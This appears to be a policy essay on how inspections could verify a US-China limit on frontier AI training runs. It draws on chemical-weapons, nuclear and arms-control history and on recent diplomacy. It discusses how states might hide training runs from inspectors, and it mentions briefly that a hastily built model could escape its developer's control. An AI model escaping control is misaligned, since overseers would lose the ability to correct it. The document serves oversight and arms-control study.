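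Inspectors could wait for a second alarm on the following day before asking for access. If the errors on different days were independent, false alarms would fall from 36 a year to about one in 27 years. Waiting would take up only one day of a 29-day run. But the errors may well not be independent, because an innocent job with a training-like rhythm could trigger the alarm every day it ran.

Developers near a compute threshold face the same problem as states testing at 150 kilotons. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors' estimates are accurate to a factor of two. A developer who wants no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to exceed it has to stay below 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimates are accurate to a factor of 1.3, the safe level rises to about 7.7 × 10^25. Better measurement therefore makes cheating harder and gives honest developers more room.

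The problem is easier to solve under the reference agreement because large runs are legal if the state declares them. Developers could declare any run that might come close to the threshold, and inspectors could check the details. The 1974 treaty's supporting documents allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly. An AI agreement could likewise let a developer declare a run late if it grows beyond its plan, as long as the developer does so before the run ends.

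The parties can also build a margin into the threshold. If they are worried about runs of 10^26 FLOP and estimates are accurate to a factor of two, they could require declarations starting at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though they would then have more declared runs to check.

### What late detection can still undo

Even if inspectors find a secret bomb programme late, much of it may still be reversible. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before outsiders could inspect them, but the IAEA could still account for the uranium. A bomb is in one place at a time, and a government that gives up its fissile material has to produce or obtain more before it can build another.

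A government can order an AI developer to delete a model's weights, but inspectors can't prove that no copy remains. Catching a run partway through may not solve this either. A model halfway through training usually works, though less well, whereas half the plutonium needed for a bomb won't explode. Developers routinely save copies during a run in case the hardware fails, so a state could keep the latest one when inspectors arrive.

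Taking away the chips still helps, because it limits how many copies of the model can run and prevents further training on that cluster. Even a late discovery gives the other state some of the warning the reference agreement is meant to provide, though the usefulness of that warning depends on how quickly the state can respond. If the state needs 60 days to prepare and train a comparable model, and the secret run takes 29, the state will finish a month behind even if it detects the run on the first day.

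## Inspecting private industry: the chemical weapons record

Private companies own most of the clusters that train frontier models, so inspectors under the reference agreement would spend much of their time on company premises. The IAEA visits private firms too, but the nuclear industry is small and governments have always watched it closely. The chemical industry is more like the AI industry. Thousands of competing companies make ordinary products with equipment that could also make weapons, and OPCW inspectors have visited their plants since the late 1990s.

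### How the companies came round

Chemical companies had good reason to resist inspection, since an inspector might learn a valuable process. But in the 1980s Iraq made poison gas partly from ingredients that Western firms had sold it, and the industry wanted to distance itself from that trade. Its American, European and Japanese associations decided to help write the rules. In September 1989, industry and government representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty.

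While the treaty was still under negotiation, more than a dozen countries also held trial inspections at working plants, including an Akzo factory in West Virginia. Negotiators learned which records and samples inspectors needed, and companies learned how much a visit would disrupt their work. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, which helped persuade it that managed access could protect real secrets. When the treaty reached the US Senate in 1997, the main American chemical trade association lobbied for it.

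An AI trial of this kind wouldn't need a treaty, because one willing company could open a data center to a team playing the part of a rival government's inspectors.

### What companies declare

The convention's requirements are strictest for plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. The table gives the convention's main declaration thresholds and the 2025 inspection counts from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

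| Class | Example | A plant must declare above | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any amount | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne a year for most chemicals | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a First World War gas | 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary carbon compounds | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

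The lower limit in the last row covers plants that already handle elements found in nerve agents and could therefore switch more easily to making those agents. An AI agreement could similarly set a lower declaration limit for clusters with very fast networks, which are easier to switch to a large training run.

The 200 inspections covered 39 countries, and almost two thirds were at plants whose products are not on any schedule. In 2015 the OPCW was making 241 inspections a year, and more than 80 countries had plants it could inspect, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). The agency planned 210 inspections for 2026, though its director-general warned in March that travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent some. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session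 of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain welcomed a return to 241 inspections in the revised budget for 2027.

These are small numbers for a worldwide industry. In Britain, 66 organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025 and inspectors visited three, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). At that rate, inspectors would visit each site about once every 22 years. There are fewer large data centers. If there are between 100 and 1,000 worldwide, as Baker estimates, 200 visits a year would be enough to inspect each one between twice a year and once every five years.

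### A day at the plant

For most Schedule 2 plants, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. Plants in the last two rows of the table get 120 hours' notice, and visits last at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them.

The visit starts with a company briefing and a tour. Inspectors compare the equipment and layout with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical, such as unusual safety equipment or pipework that doesn't fit the stated product. At Schedule 2 plants, they also check production and shipping records to see whether any of the chemical has gone missing. Before leaving, they discuss their preliminary findings with the company so that it can clear up any misunderstandings before they go into a report.

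Inspectors may also ask for samples, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. A full analysis could reveal a secret recipe, so the inspectors' software can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. This information barrier is in ordinary use, whereas the warhead devices have never been used outside the laboratory. It works because the parties agreed in advance which chemicals to check for, and because a nerve agent has a recognisable chemical signature. An AI inspector could use a similar device to check whether a training record matches a declared run, but nobody has a comparable list of signatures for dangerous models.

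The OPCW classifies company data by sensitivity, gives access only to staff who need it, and binds them to secrecy. A separate commission settles disputes over leaks. Outsiders still try to break into the agency's systems. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its wireless network from a car park next door. The OPCW reports that it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign between its council sessions of October 2025 and March 2026. A secretariat that knew where every covered chip was, and when each large training run would start, would attract at least as much attention from hackers.

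### The law behind the visit

A treaty binds states, so each state needs its own law to make companies admit inspectors. The convention requires members to pass such laws and to set up a national authority, which collects companies' reports and deals with the OPCW.

Britain's authority contacts about 350 organisations a year. The Chemical Weapons Act requires companies, universities and individuals to supply information and admit inspectors, and anyone who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025. Companies report their activity for the past year and their plans for the next, so inspectors can compare the forecast with the result. Another 253 organisations fell below the thresholds for individual declarations, and the authority sent the OPCW only combined national figures for them. Small computing clusters could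 be reported this way, which would spare universities most of the paperwork and still let inspectors check the national total against chip sales.

National law can also weaken a treaty. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the United States doesn't allow samples to leave the country for analysis. The convention contains no such exceptions. If the United States or China wrote a similar exception into its AI law, it would probably cover the clusters that most worried the other side.

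### The biological protocol

Governments tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention a similar system. Negotiations began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a full draft. Under it, states would have declared certain laboratories, vaccine plants and defence programmes. Inspectors would have made a limited number of visits to randomly chosen sites and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. It argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger US defence research and companies' secrets. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. The American drug industry had opposed random visits, and it had never worked with the negotiators as closely as the chemical companies had.

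The drug companies had a reasonable objection to sampling. A sample from a chemical plant shows what the plant makes, but a rival could grow a few cells of a production microbe into as large a supply as it wanted. An inspector who took a swab could therefore be taking the asset itself. Model weights are much more like the microbe than the chemical sample, so AI companies have similar grounds for objecting.

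But industry probably wasn't the decisive reason. European governments supported the protocol even though they had large drug companies too. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which the US government is unlikely to have wanted to explain to inspectors. The doubts about detection were also reasonable, because a state can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny stock in ordinary equipment. Winning over AI companies early would remove one obstacle, but governments with secret clusters of their own might still refuse.

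### A right that nobody has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits cover declared plants. For any other site, a member can demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory. That member can't refuse the inspection, as Wasil and colleagues note, but it can limit what inspectors see.

The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council of 41 states. The council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, which takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the inspectors to a perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108. Meanwhile the state, and then the inspectors, must record the vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, the inspectors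 have up to 84 hours.

The host can therefore have 120 hours between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. An AI operator could erase the record of a training run in minutes.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and each year without a request makes the first one look more drastic. The accuser has to name a target, and may have to reveal intelligence to choose the right building. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence and may respond with its own accusation. Governments also have gentler options, such as asking for clarification or inviting OPCW experts to their own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning.

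The agency can't investigate an allegation without a request. In March 2026 its director-general said that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan were of serious concern, but that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had no authority to act on his own initiative.

It is hard to tell how much the unused right to demand a challenge inspection deters cheating. A state planning a secret plant has to allow for such an inspection, but after almost 30 years without one, it may consider that unlikely.

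### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. US intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died. Under Russian and American pressure, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert air strikes (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). It acceded on 14 September and submitted its declaration on 24 October (B2, *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons*, 2013).

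Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships carried the most dangerous of them out of the country in 2014, during the civil war. Inspectors have since verified the destruction of everything removed and of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This ensured that the destroyed chemicals could not be used as weapons, even if the government had kept others back.

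Syria had withheld a good deal. From 2014 the OPCW's experts reported 26 gaps and contradictions in its declaration, some involving large quantities of nerve agents and munitions. By May 2026 they had resolved seven.

The attacks also continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors had kept samples of a sarin ingredient from Syria's declared stock, and investigators found matching impurities in the sarin from the town. Syria's declaration thus helped identify the culprit years later. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise keep hashes or sealed copies of declared models to compare with models found elsewhere.

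At first, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations decided who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and the following year the OPCW's members gave the agency its own team to name those responsible. In its first report, in 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Latamenah. In its fifth, in January 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

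In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions, but Syria did neither. In April 2021, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend rights that included Syria's vote, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Newsday reported that no member had ever received such a sanction.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information pointing to more than 100 others. Its teams interviewed former weapons scientists and scanned tens of thousands of pages of records. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability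 for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that any finds needed careful, depoliticised verification.

In June, Syria added a production facility, two stores and the hidden munitions to its declaration. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* records that the council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. Under the original terms, Syria had to resolve every open question first, but in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to take progress into account. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

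Syria's account of its chemical weapons may never be complete. The country's ambassador to the OPCW said he didn't believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" was possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, and Israel bombed weapons sites after Assad fell.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026. They had asked the authorities to guard the cylinders, but somebody removed them on 24 December and reportedly scrapped them. An inspector of AI training with a tip about a warehouse full of chips would need a way to secure the building the same day, even if the visit had to wait.

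The OPCW did better in Syria than the IAEA had in Iraq before 1991, because it knew that Syria's declaration was wrong and said so month after month. But it couldn't establish the truth without access to people, papers and sites that Assad's government controlled. An AI inspectorate should likewise have the right to report that it can't confirm a declaration, even when it can't prove a violation.

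### Is dual use really harder in AI?

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw lessons from past inspections in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for Uppsala University after a two-day research event in April 2026. They argue that dual use is harder to handle in AI because the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use.

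A computing cluster is equipment, so it is less like sarin itself than like the reactors and ingredients used to make it, which have many civilian uses. One ingredient, phosphorus trichloride, is a Schedule 3 chemical also used to make pesticides and flame retardants. Another, isopropyl alcohol, is sold in pharmacies and is on no schedule. The British government notes that industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Most OPCW industry visits are to plants that do legitimate business but could be misused, and the same would be true of most visits to data centers.

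The Uppsala group is right about the final stage of the process. A chemical inspector can look for a substance that has almost no innocent reason to be there, and a laboratory can identify it. A model that designs medicines might also be able to design poisons with the same weights, so an inspector would have to judge what the model can do. This is a serious difficulty for any agreement that limits capabilities. The reference agreement mostly avoids it because its inspectors check how large a training run was and whether the state declared it.

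### Monitoring first, visits second

The group studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution carried out the inspections 47 per cent of the time, and its inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

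Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their design for an AI treaty with many members on this. A new organisation would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would follow up on anomalies and requests from states, and routinely visit the largest sites. The organisation would deal with industry much as the OPCW does, and its technology would resemble the nuclear test ban's sensor network.

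The proposal would also let an anomaly in the data trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. According to the proposal, challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron. That can't fully explain why they go unused, because a patron would need 30 other council members to block a request under the chemical treaty. But an automatic trigger would also spare governments the other drawbacks of accusing someone, and it's probably the best idea in the proposal.

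The trigger has two limits. Instruments such as power meters would raise too many false alarms for every alarm to lead to a full challenge inspection. Inspectors would first have to ask a question or request a recomputation, and visit only if the answer didn't satisfy them. The trigger also needs data, and a hidden site has no treaty meter. Grid records or missing chips might still set it off, but a tip from a spy or an employee wouldn't, so somebody would have to decide whether to act on the tip.

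The historical pattern suggests that American and Chinese inspectors would visit each other's sites under the reference agreement. Daley's joint secretariat would be unusual for a two-party treaty, but it might make an automatic trigger easier to accept because neither government would activate it.

Staffing could also be a problem. The Uppsala group puts inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced staff. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each a year would cost $100 million, two thirds of the IAEA's verification budget in 2022. Some inspectors could be paid less, since counting chips doesn't take a leading researcher. People who can recompute training runs and look for disguised ones would be harder to find.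 An inspector who hopes for a job at the company under inspection also has a conflict of interest.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to promise outsiders some access without a treaty requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported that month. Depending on the terms, such evaluators could test models before release and follow work day by day, and so learn more than an OPCW inspector learns about a chemical plant in 24 hours. But the access is voluntary, and a company could withdraw it.

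On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor of internal controls can check whether a company follows its own procedures without an inventory of its chips or an account of what each cluster computed.

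State laws are binding, but so far they mostly require documents. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code.

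Beijing would not learn from any of these arrangements what an American company had trained, nor would Washington learn what a Chinese one had. A treaty inspector works for an organisation to which both governments belong, starts from a declaration that is supposed to be complete, and has a legal right to enter. Embedded evaluators could still help prepare for treaty inspections by listing the records needed to reconstruct one training run and the secrets exposed in the process. Those lists could give negotiators the kind of evidence that the chemical industry's trial inspections produced before there was a treaty.

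## Why states accept inspection, and what happens when one breaks the rules

Governments took decades to give inspectors a legal right to enter. The first American plan for controlling nuclear energy would have created sweeping international powers all at once, and it failed. The systems that worked started small and grew, often after a shock.

### From the Baruch Plan to inspectors at missile bases

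In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from the uranium mines on. An earlier State Department study had concluded that inspectors alone couldn't police plants under national control. Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing punishment for a violation. Under his plan the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

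The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open itself to inspection first and trust the United States to disarm later. Moscow proposed the reverse, that states ban and destroy all bombs first and then discuss controls. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

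The IAEA started in 1957 with far less power. Baker points out that its safeguards covered only research reactors at first and later spread to every nuclear facility in a state. The agency adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961. It adopted the Additional Protocol 36 years later, after failing to detect Iraq's secret programme.

States also wanted the burden to be fair. Baker's list of pressures on negotiators includes national competitiveness, privacy rights and a wish to avoid passing new laws, as well as secrecy and cost. In the 1960s, West German and Japanese companies didn't want to open their plants to inspectors while American competitors kept theirs closed. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear sites in the United States. The offer helped answer the companies' complaint, though the agency has used it sparingly.

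The SALT I agreements of 1972, the first limits on long-range missiles, involved no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide missiles from them. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at military exercises on its territory, under an agreement among 35 states. The INF Treaty of 1987 let American inspectors into missile bases. START I then extended inspections to long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

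Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect design. It is weaker evidence that a modest AI agreement would grow stronger, because it leaves out the modest agreements that never did. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectors. Nuclear verification also improved slowly. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so an AI inspectorate couldn't spend decades learning from its failures.

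### What happened after violations came to light

In April 1993, after North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected waste sites, the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The council only asked North Korea to reconsider, but in a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years.

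In late 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had already used the rest of the notice period in 1993. The IAEA's board again referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. North Korea exploded its first bomb in October 2006, almost four years after the inspectors left.

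Pressure worked better in the case of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. A 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, and this one was deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites. The Soviet Union wanted START I, and the United States refused to conclude it until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. Even so, the Soviet foreign minister did not admit the violation until 1989, six years after the radar was spotted. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

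Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty was harder to prove. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, but let states use a fixed launcher on land to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials said Russia had flown a cruise missile called the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look lawful alone, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile.

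The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. It accused Russia publicly in July 2014 but didn't name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations, including about American launchers in Romania. Talks and sanctions on Russian companies didn't stop Russia from deploying the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Baker fairly counts the development of a banned missile among the attempts that verification detected, but detection didn't save the treaty.

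When Russia suspended New START in 2023, President Putin blamed American support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. A crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections in much the same way, even if both sides had complied.

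The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement before President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had resumed applying in 2016, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Inspectors went on reporting Iran's growing stock. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. By the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Counting only the uranium-235, that is

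440.9 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

In November 2025 the IAEA said its inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but had been unable to verify this stock of uranium since the attacks. The 2025 bombing damaged enrichment plants, but it also caused the inspectors to lose track of the uranium. The United States carried out another military operation against Iran in spring 2026, according to an article on confidence-building measures in War on the Rocks (2026).

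Before 1991, Iraq's violations went undetected. In the later cases, governments knew or strongly suspected what was happening, but they either disagreed about how to respond or had no penalty that would change the other side's mind, so better sensors would have made little difference. Slow responses would be an even bigger problem for AI, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The parties would therefore need to agree on the response before anyone broke the rules.

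### Would the leader sign?

Baker argues that preparation can make the obstacles to verifying AI agreements no larger than those states have managed before. Engineers would develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets or adding much to the chips' cost. Governments would set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that could expand later.

A small early system matters because lawyers, officials and companies would otherwise have to decide whether to accept inspectors, new laws and access to private data centers all at once, in the middle of a crisis and without precedent. It would let them learn, while the stakes were low, whether inspections leaked secrets or disrupted work. Once they wanted stronger checks, they could extend existing powers.

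Baker says he is considering only verification and that negotiations could fail for other reasons. The best one sceptics offer is that a state expecting a lasting lead in AI has little reason to warn its rival, as Daley acknowledges in War on the Rocks. Such a race lacks the rough equality on which some nuclear agreements partly rested.

A simple inequality shows why parity matters. Suppose a state will accept monitoring if

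p × W < q × L

where p is the chance that secrecy would bring it a lasting lead, W is how much it values that lead, q is the chance that its rival would otherwise gain one by surprise, and L is how much it would lose as a result. If both chances are 20 per cent, the state signs as long as it fears losing more than it wants to win. If it gives itself a 40 per cent chance and its rival 10 per cent, losing has to seem more than four times as bad as winning seems good.

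Some of the history supports the sceptics. The Baruch Plan failed while one country had a monopoly, and SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. But leading states have accepted limits too. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, yet it agreed to equality with Britain in battleships, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for a race. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military value.

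Washington expected to gain little from staying ahead in those cases, but it expects to gain a great deal from staying ahead in AI. War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

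The sceptics look right about the present, but Baker and Daley are mostly answering different questions, and the answer to Daley's can change quickly. A government might become less sure of its lead, which raises q. It might also conclude that a model built in a hurry could escape its developer's control, which lowers W for both sides. Baker's preparations would matter most then, because neither government would want to wait years for engineers to design a meter.

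### One side moving first

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) finds the comparison with nuclear arms control useful as a warning about racing and as a source of ideas, but sees limits to copying its treaties. A treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty could stigmatize the most dangerous uses of AI. But that treaty took about 25 years to establish, and nuclear weapons are much harder to copy than AI. Governments also guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas private companies develop most AI.

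McNamara's most practical suggestion comes from a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One state takes a voluntary step, keeps to it, and presses the others to match it. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The treaty banning such tests followed within two months. AI companies' recent pledges to admit outside evaluators began similarly, when one company committed itself and another promised to match it.

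McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to make such a move, partly because it is behind and would benefit from a slower race. But when a state that is behind shows restraint, the leaders lose nothing and have little reason to reciprocate. A small step by Washington or Beijing, such as publishing the compute used in its largest civilian training run, would probably have more effect.

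### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This authority could inspect systems and require audits above a certain level of capability or compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the research institute MIRI, propose much stricter controls. Until developers could proceed safely, a coalition led by the United States and China would use compute thresholds and chip tracking to restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research.

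The IAEA is a poor model for inspecting American and Chinese AI clusters because its compulsory inspections apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only under voluntary arrangements. From 1996 to 2002, the agency worked with the United States and Russia on a system for verifying material from their weapons programmes, including devices to hide secret measurements, but neither country placed any material under it.

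Enforcement would be weaker too. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any penalty against themselves. Baruch saw this problem in 1946 and proposed removing the veto over such penalties, which was one reason Moscow rejected his plan.

In a bilateral agreement, each government's own inspectors would see the evidence, so neither would have to rely on an agency that the other might have infiltrated. Each could also respond directly by withholding the same access from the other. But the two countries can't inspect a cluster in a third without its permission, and both could rent chips abroad. An international agency would be better suited to inspecting those sites, and to inspecting smaller AI powers that might resent inspectors from Washington or Beijing.

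The two designs therefore suit different jobs. The reference agreement could begin with American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's sites and a joint secretariat keeping the records. Other countries could join later under an agency with its own inspectors. If the agency had to come first, negotiators would spend years on its membership and voting rules before anyone inspected a cluster.

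### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In January 2024 McNamara said a summit between President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had produced a "nebulous agreement" for more talks on AI. The two governments' agreements have since become more specific, but not about verification. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

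The U.S. and Chinese official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China's State Council called it the AI dialogue and said "in November". War on the Rocks notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings.

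Such measures can be useful. The same article describes how American leaders used the 1963 hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and how it eventually led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in both capitals. But the state that has an incident decides whether to report it, so a channel can't reveal what a government wants to hide. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

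On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

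That promise would be much harder to verify than the reference agreement. A large cluster uses electricity and fills a building, but a rule about who approves a strike exists only in procedures and software. Inspectors would have to see how an army makes its most secret decisions, and a commander could still ignore the rule in wartime.

Trump's public position leaves little room for limits. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, though he also said "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).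 In these remarks, neither leader offered inspections. The reference agreement would conflict less with Trump's objection than a cap would, because it lets both sides train models of any size.

On 24 November, before the next round, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date for that round, that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September, and that officials were preparing the next one through the two countries' trade talks. This arrangement gives the dialogue access to people with real authority, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade dispute that could easily interrupt it.

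### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation to explore what verification could and couldn't do for the two countries. They argue that it could let each pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them.

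Inspectors can check a policy goal once it is restated as a concrete claim. "Neither side should surprise the other" is too vague to check. "No cluster on this list performed a training run above 10^26 FLOP between January and March without advance notice" is specific enough, because it names the sites, the amount of compute and the period, so inspectors know what evidence would prove it false.

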